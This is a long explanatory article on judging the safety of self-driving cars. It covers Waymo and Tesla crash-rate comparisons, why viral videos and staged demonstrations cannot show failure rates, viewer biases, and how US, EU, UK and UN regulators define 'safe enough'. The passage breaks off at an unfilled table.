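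The results varied by city, so an overall average can be a poor guide to how a robotaxi compares with human drivers in any one city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

Sixty-four crashes are enough for a fairly precise estimate. If Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate, human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes in 50 million miles. Accounting only for chance, the 95% range for the reduction is about 59% to 75%.

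Waymo's own researchers also use road-specific benchmarks for human drivers, like those of Scanlon and colleagues. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, did so in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

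Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers in the same areas would have had 78 and 26 over that distance. Liability claims seek compensation from the company, so they largely leave out crashes in which another driver ran into a waiting robotaxi.

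In 2024 researchers from universities, insurers and industry used lessons from such work to write the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Its 15 recommendations cover a comparison's validity, transparency and interpretation. They include comparing the same kinds of crash under similar driving conditions and explaining choices well enough for others to repeat the work. The fourfold and eightfold claims don't follow the first of these, and neither does Tesla's headline comparison of airbag crashes with tow-aways.

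### Objections to Waymo's record

Critics often object that Waymo's staff wrote most of the research and chose the benchmarks. The IIHS result is a good response to this, but it isn't completely separate from Waymo's work, because Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, also co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers.

The IIHS filter also relies on judgement, because the researchers had to guess which crashes a person would have reported. But Waymo's crash rate would still be lower than the human rate even if many of those guesses were wrong. The rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 of Waymo's driverless crashes. They excluded 577 crashes in total, including those of other companies and those with human supervisors.

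David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Grzelewski, doubts that anyone yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He wrote this before the IIHS study appeared, but his concern still partly applies because matching by city does not guarantee the same streets, hours or weather. During the study period, Waymo's public service kept mostly to surface streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile than on freeways. If the human figures include freeways, that difference makes Waymo look worse. Avoiding bad weather or difficult places would make it look better.

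As in Tesla's comparisons, the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re addressed the problem of old cars by separately comparing Waymo with recent models, many of which had features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, though a sober driver may do better than the average for that group.

Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a firm conclusion about deaths. Its cars had driven 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only about 2.4 deaths over that distance. A fleet with a low crash rate can also still have specific faults. Grzelewski reports that federal regulators were investigating Waymo's cars for illegally passing stopped school buses.

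### Applying the same filter to Tesla

Tesla's crash descriptions are public, so someone could now apply the IIHS filter to them. The filter might keep only a few of the first 17 crashes, such as the one where a bus sideswiped a Tesla and the one where a truck hit a Tesla from behind. It might even exclude the crash with the most serious injury, because the monitor reported pain only later.

The IIHS figures also imply a better human baseline than those in the February articles. By the IIHS figures, people would have had 200 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles in those four cities, or about one every 250,000 miles. At that rate, people would have had about eight crashes in the 2 million miles that Tesla's driverless cars had covered by September.

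If 22% of Tesla's 24 driverless crashes passed the filter, as in the IIHS data, about five would remain. The ratio would then be roughly 0.7, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.5. Tesla's share could be higher, because NHTSA no longer requires reports of some trivial damage that the older data included. At twice the share, the ratio would be about 1.3. The September data therefore cannot show whether Tesla's driverless cars crash more or less often than people.

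Crash data from the autumn could give a much clearer answer if the 10 million autonomous miles Tesla announced in December were all driverless. Eight million miles in nine weeks is plausible for a growing taxi fleet, since 1,000 cars would each have to drive about 130 miles a day. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 40 police-reportable crashes, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 13. A fleet with one of those crash rates would rarely produce the other count by chance. But the crash reports from October and November are not yet public.

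To complete the comparison, Tesla would need to publish its mileage by city and month, including miles driven empty between passengers, with separate totals for cars with monitors, cars without them and test cars. A breakdown by road type and hour would also help, because the service has changed. Tesla's driverless service in Austin once stopped at 11 p.m., but its robotaxis now run around the clock, according to Loynds. Researchers would also need to know how many times remote operators drove the cars. An operator may have prevented a crash on some of those occasions, and counting those miles as autonomous would wrongly credit the software.

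## What videos of failures and of flawless drives can show

Federal crash files reach the public weeks or months late and leave out near misses. Videos appear within hours and can show a Tesla running a red light or drifting into the wrong lane without hitting anything. One good video can prove that the car makes a certain mistake, but estimating how often it does, even from a thousand videos, requires knowing how people chose them and how many miles of driving they came from.

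### Why clips give no rate

People post the drives on which something happened and don't report the uneventful miles before the mistake. The number of clips depends on how often the software makes mistakes and on whether the owner noticed, saved the recording and thought anyone would watch it.

In early 2026 Tesla's customers drove more than 20 million miles a day on FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada. If the software made one serious mistake every 100,000 miles, it would make about 200 a day. If owners posted 1% of those, people following the subject would see about two new clips a day, yet an owner who drives 10,000 miles a year on FSD would experience a serious mistake about once a decade.

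| | Miles a day | Miles per serious mistake | Mistakes a day | Share posted | New clips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 million | 100,000 | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Ten times safer, ten times the driving | 200 million | 1 million | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Same software, nearly twice the driving | 38 million | 100,000 | 380 | 1% | 3.8 |
| Same software and driving, keener posters | 20 million | 100,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 |

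In the second row, the software has improved tenfold but the stream of clips looks exactly the same, so anybody who judges Tesla by the clips would miss the improvement.

The third row is close to what happened in 2026. Daily mileage on FSD rose from 14 million at the start of the year to about 29 million in late April, according to a 2026 report by the Chinese news outlet 一电快讯. By November the total had reached 27.5 billion km (about 17.1 billion miles), according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。* (2026). If that total measures the same thing as the 10 billion miles Tesla announced in May, owners averaged about 38 million miles a day between May and November. If the software and people's posting habits had stayed the same, the growth in daily mileage since January would have multiplied the number of clips by 2.7.

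Comparing the number of FSD failure videos with the number of clips of human drivers' mistakes can't show which drives more safely either, because FSD's mistakes are far more likely to be recorded. FSD relies on eight cameras that see all around the car, and the owner can save the last few minutes of footage. Most other cars record nothing unless the owner buys a dashcam. Owners also have more reason to share a video of FSD running a red light, which may interest people curious about the software, than one of themselves doing it, which is evidence against them.

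Americans drive about 9 billion miles a day, 450 times the distance in the starting example. If they also made one serious mistake every 100,000 miles, they would make 90,000 a day. If only one of these became a popular video, there would be one popular video a day of human mistakes and two of FSD mistakes, even though people and FSD were equally safe per mile.

Researchers who work from online footage have the same difficulty. For their study of mistakes under automated control, Xiang and colleagues searched five video platforms for words such as "fail", "wrong" and "emergency", and discarded many normal drives. Of the 277 clips they kept, 43% showed risky lane changes or wrong turns and only 7% showed traffic violations such as running a red light. Those percentages describe what people upload, and the researchers warn that drivers may prefer to post the car's errors rather than their own.

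Footage selected at random from all driving could show how often something happens. Tesla did something partly like this in its submission to European regulators, examining 708 randomly selected moments when FSD was exceeding the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. Random selection makes this a fairer picture of FSD's speeding than any set of viral clips. But the sample included only moments of speeding, so it cannot show how much of the time FSD speeds.

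### What a clean drive rules out

Videos of flawless drives usually include the mileage, but it is far too small to show that serious mistakes are rare. By the rule of three, a 50-mile drive without an intervention rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one intervention per 17 miles. A system that needed a takeover every 50 miles on average would still complete the drive without one 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one serious mistake per 100,000 miles would take 300,000 miles without such a mistake, or 6,000 consecutive 50-mile drives.

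Even this assumes that the owner would have posted the drive however it went. Suppose the software needs a takeover every 25 miles on average, and an owner films ten 50-mile drives and posts the best one. The chance that at least one of the ten needs no takeover is about three in four. Among hundreds of thousands of owners, some are certain to have such drives, and they are the most likely to post.

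A long flawless drive shows that the software can handle every junction and merge on that route, at least once and in those conditions. Tesla has published one or more flawless drives that did not show this.

### Tesla's 2016 film and later demonstrations

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute film of a car driving itself. According to Fortune (2023), the car travelled along side streets and a highway and then parked, while the man in the driver's seat never took hold of the wheel. An opening caption stated that he was "only there for legal reasons". Musk tweeted that the car had driven with "no human input at all".

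Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's Autopilot software, gave a different account under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over the death of a former Apple engineer in a 2018 crash. The film showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and moving off when it turned green, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The team had made a 3D map of a route chosen in advance. Drivers had to take over during practice runs, and one test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself.

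In testimony quoted by Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023), Elluswamy said the film's purpose was "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016" but to show what Tesla could build. That is a legitimate purpose, but viewers had no way of knowing it, because neither the caption nor Musk's tweet mentioned the map, the earlier attempts or the differences between the demonstration car and the one on sale.

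A video of a flawless drive can mislead even if every frame is genuine. If a system fails on nine runs out of ten, a crew that makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of filming at least one clean run. A viewer who sees only that run learns almost nothing about the failure rate, even by analyzing the video frame by frame.

Tesla also rehearsed later public displays. Before it presented the Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the prototypes along the route every night for weeks, from 6 p.m. until dawn, two former employees told Reuters. Colleagues spent hundreds of hours labelling kerbs and road markings in the footage. For months before the Austin robotaxi launch, Tesla filmed and labelled the small zone where the cars would operate.

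Preparing a route is a sensible way to make driving on it safer, and Waymo maps each city before it starts service there. But Musk presented Tesla's technology as a general solution that needed no detailed local maps, and a rehearsed drive around a studio lot is not evidence that it was one.

Tesla is more open about the origin of the videos in its European submission. It labels the main compilations as the work of its own engineering drivers and states that FSD was active throughout each one "with no driver interventions". The compilations show FSD avoiding collisions at the last second, driving in snow and heavy rain, and passing through roadworks. Another video shows tests on a closed track. Tesla calls the footage "qualitative validation" and presents it as a supplement to its collision statistics.

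Leaving out interventions removes what a regulator would want to count. In the same submission, Tesla's test drivers recorded about one failed test every 10 km on fixed routes through European cities. Even if the failures were spread randomly, about 90% of one-kilometre stretches would contain none. An editor could therefore compile hours of clean driving from a system that failed that often.

Videos of FSD avoiding collisions are more informative because they show an ability that clips of failures leave out. But a viewer cannot tell from them how often FSD fails to handle the same hazard, or whether an attentive driver would have avoided the danger by slowing down earlier. Tesla also notes that some of the videos may show a reconstruction of the car's screen, which is not independent evidence of what the software was doing at the time.

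### The Dawn Project's school buses and dummies

The Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's software, has publicized staged failures in Super Bowl advertisements. Its 2023 and 2024 advertisements showed Teslas on FSD failing to stop for school buses with flashing lights and stop signs out, according to Reuters. The 2023 advertisement, which ran in Washington and several state capitals, also showed a Tesla knocking down a child-sized dummy. The group's founder, Dan O'Dowd, has both expertise and a commercial interest in the field because he runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems to carmakers.

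The dummy tests had been in dispute since 2022. Tesla's supporters objected that the first video did not clearly show FSD engaged, that rows of traffic cones made the track unlike any real road, and that the driver might have been pressing the accelerator. Tesla accused O'Dowd's group of misrepresenting the software and demanded that it take its videos down. O'Dowd refused, and the group released more footage and a sworn statement from the driver. Some Tesla owners filmed their own tests, in which the cars stopped for dummies and for the owners' children. YouTube removed some of those videos.

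Critics' and supporters' videos could both be genuine. If a car stops for nine dummies in ten, repeated tests will eventually give critics a video of it hitting one and supporters a video of it stopping, so the number of attempts matters.

In June 2025 the group repeated its school-bus test on a street in Austin, this time with witnesses and a count of the failures. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reported that the Tesla failed all six times, driving past the bus's stop signs at full speed and running over the dummies. Engadget's *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* (2025) reported eight collisions in a row, perhaps because the two outlets counted different runs. A local activist named Womack told Streetsblog USA (2025) that he had not believed the car would ignore the bus completely until he saw it happen. One of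 the testers said they had tried the test many times and the failure was "not a rare case".

Six failures in six attempts are good evidence about that set-up. If the car had a 50% chance of stopping on each attempt, it would fail six times in a row less than 2% of the time. With 95% confidence, its chance of failing in that set-up was at least 60%.

That figure applies to one street, one arrangement of bus and dummy, and one version of the software. The six runs were so alike that they were more like one test repeated than six different tests. The driver also let the car carry on, which is reasonable in a test but is not how Tesla tells people to use the software. To estimate how many children FSD endangers, we would also need to know how often its users meet a stopped school bus with a child crossing and how often they would fail to brake, and the advertisements include neither number.

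Evidence that FSD has trouble with school buses also comes from outside the Dawn Project. Five former Tesla employees told Reuters that the company had teams working on the problem, and two had seen clips from customers' cars like those in the Dawn Project's advertisements. Similar failures in ordinary driving greatly weaken the objection that staging caused the failures in the Dawn Project's tests.

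### Mark Rober's painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer and one of the most popular YouTubers, tested a Tesla Model Y and a Lexus against six obstacles. The Lexus had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and it stopped every time. The Tesla stopped for a child-sized dummy standing in the road, for one that moved out suddenly and for one in front of dazzling lights. It hit the dummy in thick artificial fog and in a heavy spray of water, and it drove through a polystyrene wall painted with a picture of the road beyond.

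Rober asked in his video's title whether a "self-driving car" could be fooled, but he tested Autopilot, not FSD. Critics also noticed that Autopilot appeared to be off when the car hit the wall, and some accused Rober of switching it off himself. He said he had not touched the controls and published a longer recording, in which Autopilot was on during the approach and shut off a fraction of a second before the crash. Under a five-second rule like the one Tesla uses for FSD, this would still count as an Autopilot crash.

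A third complaint was that Luminar, the lidar company that supplied the rival car, stood to gain from the result. Rober denied that Luminar had paid him. The connection is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the test, but it does not explain why the Tesla drove through the wall.

Within days, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test using FSD. A Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer did not react to a painted wall, while a Cybertruck with Hardware 4 and newer software stopped for one. This supports the complaint about the title, because a result for Autopilot evidently does not apply to every version of FSD. But it also shows that FSD on older cars had the same weakness. Neither video includes enough runs to measure how much the systems differ.

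The painted wall made the video famous, but it is the least useful of the six tests because drivers don't encounter painted walls on the road. Fog and heavy rain are real driving hazards, and NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in similar conditions. A more valuable sequel would have tested several versions of the software in several densities of fog and published every run.

### The first robotaxi rides

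The clips from Tesla's robotaxi launch in Austin on June 22, 2025, are unusual because the people who filmed them mostly wanted the service to succeed. Tesla had chosen the riders, many of them investors or online supporters, and they posted hours of trouble-free driving. In a report republished by Carrier Management (2025), Reuters also verified the locations of at least 11 videos of problems from the first few days. The cars in these videos braked sharply for no visible reason, exceeded the speed limit, mounted a kerb and let passengers out in the middle of wide roads, but none crashed.

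The fleet's mileage over the period of these clips can be roughly estimated. The cars covered 7,000 miles in their first 31 days, according to Fortune (2025), or about 225 miles a day. At that pace, they would have driven about 900 miles in the four days before the Reuters report, with one verified problem about every 80 miles. They may have driven more than average in those first days, but even if they drove three times as far, riders posted a problem about every 250 miles. The problems ranged from trivial to serious, and any that nobody filmed would make the true rate higher.

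The most-watched clip shows why people can disagree about a video that everyone accepts as real. Rob Maurer, an investor, posted a video of his entire first ride, ten miles across the south of the city. About seven minutes in, the car was waiting to turn left with its indicator on. The steering wheel wobbled, and the car went straight ahead into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Reuters timed the car in that lane at about 6 seconds, and CBS News at 10.

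Maurer said in his commentary that no vehicles were in sight, "so this wasn't a safety issue". Reuters noted that a car behind had honked. Both may be right, because the empty oncoming lane posed no danger to the driver behind. But the error was dangerous if the software would have done the same with a lorry approaching, and the video cannot show whether it would have. The video also doesn't show who brought the car back. Engadget observed that the monitor in the passenger seat did not seem to act and that a remote supervisor might have.

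Experts disagreed about the launch footage. Koopman called it "awfully early" for so many videos of poor driving. Alain Kornhauser, who studies transport at Princeton, thought the cars had handled the situations "likely better than even good drivers", and argued that driving slower than the surrounding traffic would have been more dangerous. That argument is fair for the speeding, but much harder to apply to driving in the wrong lane or dropping passengers at a busy junction, which Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas, called "pretty dangerous".

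The videos were also a better record than Austin's public log of incidents with automated vehicles. The log gained one Tesla entry that week, for a car that braked abruptly as it passed police vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's newly launched robotaxi service experiences driving issues, traffic problems* (2025). The videos led NHTSA to contact Tesla the day after the launch, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*.

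### How people judge what they have seen

A viewer who knows all this may still feel, after an hour of crash videos, that FSD crashes constantly. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and vivid examples like these crashes come to mind easily.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), the psychologists who named the effect, demonstrated it with lists of names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. The famous names were easier to recall, and listeners mistook that ease for greater number. The experiment did not measure how far Tesla clips distort anyone's estimate, but footage of a car heading toward a child is more memorable than a celebrity's name.

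In ratings that Xiang and colleagues collected on a scale from 1 to 7, how risky a scene looked depended much more on how bad the possible accident would be than on how likely it seemed (standardised regression coefficients of 0.77 and 0.30). Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, so someone who attends mainly to severity will overrate rare disasters. Viewers who also saw the mistake gave an average rating of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for those who did not.

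Other experiments have tested whether people hold automated cars to a stricter standard. Liu, Du and Xu (2019) ran five, in which a total of 1,267 participants read about crashes involving either a human-driven or a self-driving car. People tended to rate the same crash as more severe when it involved the self-driving car, even if someone else had caused it. In a separate survey, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people how much traffic risk was acceptable. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate both equally.

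It can be reasonable to want a machine to be safer than the average human driver, since that average includes drunk drivers. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault is also present in every car that runs the same version. The reaction described in the first of Liu's studies is harder to defend, because the injuries are the same whoever was driving.

The bias can also favour the software. Awad and colleagues (2020) described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. When only one had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Most clips of FSD failing involve errors by both, because the supervising driver could have braked sooner. Viewers may therefore be too quick to excuse the software, particularly if Tesla or its supporters point out that the driver was responsible.

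Viewers may also blame the car more for the same error when a clip ends with the driver stepping in. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, viewers rated the car's responsibility at 5.2 out of 7 when the driver stepped in and 4.3 when nobody did, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### What video can establish

One authentic clip is enough to prove that a failure is possible. If it shows FSD running a red light, any car with the same software and sensors could do the same at a similar junction in similar light, whereas a clip of a person running a red light shows little about other drivers.

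Tesla's engineers use clips this way. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started new projects because of social-media posts or news reports about FSD's mistakes. One project began with a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another dealt with railway crossings. Tesla also had a team, known informally as the "trauma team", that reviewed near misses with pedestrians. It hardly matters for this work that clips are a biased sample, because engineers looking for faults want a sample that over-represents failures.

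Several clips of the same failure can show that it is repeatable. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation of traffic violations on FSD, NHTSA judged one fault repeatable partly because several cars had gone through a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla then acted to fix the problem there. A mistake that recurs in one place is unlikely to be a freak event, and anyone can go back after an update to check whether it still happens.

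Video also preserves the order and timing of events, which crash reports mostly lack because Tesla withholds its descriptions of crashes on Autopilot and FSD (Supervised). Maurer's recording shows the indicator, the wobble and the crossing of the line, and a viewer can count the seconds in which a supervising driver might have reacted. Whether supervision can work depends on that time. A driver has time to brake if the car edges slowly toward a red light, but even an attentive driver may not have time to react if it swerves into the opposite lane without warning.

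Finally, a clip can show an error that attentive people rarely make. Hardly anyone signals left, waits in the left-turn lane and then drives straight into the oncoming lane. Such errors are worrying even at a low overall crash rate, because other road users do not expect them. But viewers can misjudge which errors are rare among people. American school-bus drivers' own counts suggest that people pass stopped school buses about 40 million times a year, though in a clip it can look like something only a machine would do. Waymo's cars have done it too, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) mentions two federal investigations into it.

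In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition relied almost entirely on three links to social-media videos. NHTSA opened a file on October 9. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that 1,000 cars could have the fault, and lists four incidents with no crashes or injuries. Three of the incidents are the videos. The fourth is a complaint, which may be the petition itself, since NHTSA gave the petition a complaint number.

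Three clips are a reasonable basis for such a request. A recording can prove one offence by showing the car's speed on its screen, the posted limit, and the flashing light or the time of day that shows the zone was active. The three clips are also consistent with the accounts of five former employees, who told Reuters that FSD clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers treated it as a low priority.

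The footage cannot show how often robotaxis speed past schools, or whether they do it more than the parents driving there. NHTSA can start investigating without knowing this, and it can demand speed records from Tesla that would cover the trips nobody filmed. Opening a file on the petition does not mean the agency has found that the cars speed. According to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026), the agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so the decision is due around January 21, 2027.

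### Questions to ask of a clip

1. Which system was on, which version, and how do we know? Rober's title suggested a self-driving car, and he had tested Autopilot.
2. Did the person decide to post before the drive or after it? Maurer's complete ride is better evidence than a ten-second extract from a drive of unknown length.
3. How many attempts did it take? The question applies equally to a dummy test and to a promotional film.
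4. Was anyone touching the controls, including an operator outside the car?
5. What happened just before the clip starts and just after it ends? A car may brake for something that has already left the picture.
6. Has anyone without a stake in the result reproduced it, and does it still happen on the current software?
7. How often do cars meet this situation? A failure at every stopped school bus and a failure at every painted wall are equally reliable, but only one of them endangers children.
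8. What would an attentive driver have done in the same place, and would anyone have filmed it?

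## What regulators accept as safe enough

American law does not require NHTSA to compare a car with human drivers, so the agency can investigate robotaxis speeding past schools without knowing how often they do it. Other legal standards require a comparison, but they differ on what to compare the car with. The same evidence could therefore show that FSD or a robotaxi is safe enough under one standard but not another.

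### Four standards

In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them later. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* stresses this difference from Europe. A pattern of dangerous failures can be enough to prove a defect. The standard is weak because nobody has put a number on "unreasonable" and NHTSA usually learns of a fault only after drivers have encountered it on the road.

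European law requires approval before sale. Under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, a manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with existing rules must show that it provides "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection" to those rules. A car with the technology should therefore be compared with a car that obeys the rules, not with an average driver in an average car. Either test results or matched crash data could meet this standard. But the existing rules mostly prescribe how a system must behave, such as when it must ask for hands on the wheel, and nobody knows what crash rate those rules produce. The approval authority therefore has to decide how to measure equivalence.

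Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard for cars that drive themselves. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. A car must also be able to travel "safely and legally", which the Act defines partly as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

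UN Regulation 157, part of a set of rules that many countries share, takes a similar approach. It requires that automated lane-keeping systems not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in, the regulation offers a model of a competent driver who begins braking about three-quarters of a second after perceiving the danger. The automated car should avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

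Simulations, track tests and records of traffic offences can help to show that a car drives carefully. But no crash database separates careful drivers from the rest, so regulators have to model how a careful driver would behave. These British and UN rules don't apply to FSD (Supervised), because a person is still driving and is already legally required to be careful and competent.

The fourth standard, a positive risk balance, requires automated cars to do less harm on average than human drivers. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017, writing that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Matched crash rates are the natural way to test it. Tesla's advertising appeals to this standard, and it is the easiest to explain, but the average includes drunk drivers and doesn't show who gets hurt.

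### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for allowing driverless cars that are only modestly safer than the average human driver comes from RAND. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Over the long term, starting early saved more lives in every scenario Kalra and Groves explored, and in many the difference exceeded half a million lives. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers begin preventing deaths at once, and driving on real roads can help developers improve them sooner.

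Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and roughly 36,000 people die in crashes. If driverless cars drove a quarter of those miles with 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 900 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for a better system would therefore mean about 9,000 more deaths, even if the early cars never improved.

But if the cars were 10% more deadly, the same policy would cause an extra 900 deaths a year. By the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock, a fleet would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate. A regulator that wants to follow the RAND policy therefore can't check the death rate first. It has to rely on more common types of crash, such as those that deploy an airbag, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

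### What a good average can hide

Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Tesla's highway comparison, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a low average crash rate is not enough to make a car safe. The car also should not shift harm on to vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent in a person. A motorist who runs a red light and hits somebody can't escape blame by pointing out that other people drive drunk. The car's maker should also correct any known pattern of failures, even if the total number of crashes is low.

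Suppose a driverless system is excellent except that it sometimes fails to detect a red light when the sun is low. The table gives invented figures for serious crashes per 100 million miles on the same streets.

| | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Driverless system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, drowsiness or distraction | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged gap or speed | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| Red light run in low sun | 5 | 1 | 20 |
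| All serious crashes | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| Crashes that hit a pedestrian | 15 | 5 | 18 |

The system passes the average-driver test because it has 70% fewer serious crashes than average drivers, and slightly fewer than careful drivers. But it has 20 crashes from running red lights for every one that careful drivers have, because careful drivers dazzled by the sun slow down until they can see the signal. Those 20 crashes are foreseeable and preventable, so the system fails the careful-driver test. It also hits more pedestrians than average drivers do, although everyone else is much safer.

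A follower of RAND could reply that banning the system would prevent 15 red-light crashes but cause 85 more crashes of the other two kinds. That is a good argument against a ban, but the company could instead disable the system in low sun. If 3% of the miles are in low sun and people drive those miles themselves, they would have about eight serious crashes and the system would have about ten on the remaining miles, reducing the total from 30 to 18.

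When a company can identify and avoid the dangerous conditions, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. They conflict more when failures are scattered and unpredictable, because the only choices are to accept the failures or give up the benefit. Koopman's position also has a drawback, because a regulator who treats every careless manoeuvre as disqualifying would hold back a machine that makes such mistakes far less often than people do. The sensible response to a red-light crash depends on whether it is one of a cluster that engineers can fix.

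### Defects without a crash rate

NHTSA looks for clusters of failures. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. The number that counts as significant depends on the circumstances, including how important the part is to safety. The government does not have to show that the vehicle crashes more often than others.

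Regulators can treat driving software as unsafe without evidence that it has caused a crash. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove an FSD feature that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, so a positive risk balance gave no reason to remove it. But drivers must stop at stop signs, and NHTSA treated software that deliberately didn't as a safety risk.

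The agency's two main investigations of FSD also began with small counts. In October 2024 it opened one, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The October 2025 investigation of traffic violations, which includes the red lights at Joppa, covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December 2025 NHTSA knew of at least 80 alleged violations.

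Owners drove 7.3 billion miles on FSD from 2021 to 2025, so those 80 reports amount to one reported violation per 91 million miles. That is not a credible estimate of the true rate, because most drivers who see their car start to run a red light brake and never report it to the government. The reports are useful because they describe similar failures, which engineers can try to reproduce.

Both investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, which the road-safety group ETSC drafted for European governments. The letter describes the low-visibility case as concerning FSD's failure to warn the driver. An open investigation is not a finding of a defect, so these two do not prove that FSD is illegal or more dangerous than human driving.

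NHTSA has also opened an investigation into FSD at railway crossings, according to a press release from Senator Markey's office (2026). When Tesla put the Cybercab into service without a steering wheel or pedals, NHTSA began auditing the technical data behind Tesla's certification of the car. The audit does not concern crashes, but how far Tesla relied on deciding that some federal standards do not apply to such a vehicle.

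### The senators' request

This system finds faults, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking an advertised crash rate. In a letter dated June 16, 2026, and published by Markey's office, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to collect data on miles travelled, the number of vehicles on the road, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. They also urged it to make companies hand over the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

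The senators also wanted reports of dangerous events that didn't involve a crash, such as traffic violations, sudden stops and cars blocking emergency crews. Those reports would help determine whether a system passes the careful-driver test, which cannot be determined from crash counts. In January, Markey had introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would require NHTSA to collect data on mileage, unplanned stops and injuries from autonomous vehicles.

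In the letter, the senators asked five questions and set a July 6 deadline for answers. The questions included whether NHTSA had ever requested the data behind Tesla's statistics and what it thought of Tesla's five-second window. NHTSA had already declined in May to add mileage to the Standing General Order, which it uses to find defects.

That is a reasonable use of the order, but it leaves open who should check the comparisons that companies publish anyway. The senators asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes, which is inaccurate because the public files still give the place, month, road type and speed.

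### The exemptions Tesla sought in Europe

European regulators had to decide what counts as safe enough, a question NHTSA can leave aside. UN Regulation 171 governs driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. According to the Finnish transport regulator Traficom (2026), manufacturers could already sell systems that steer, provided drivers kept their hands on the wheel, and regulators could approve hands-off systems for motorways. Ford and BMW have such approvals. FSD goes further because it allows hands-off driving on most roads.

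Tesla argued that the regulation suits software that follows explicit rules, while FSD is a neural network that learns to drive from examples. The company asked for five exemptions and offered evidence for each.

| What Tesla wanted FSD to be allowed to do | Main evidence Tesla gave | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
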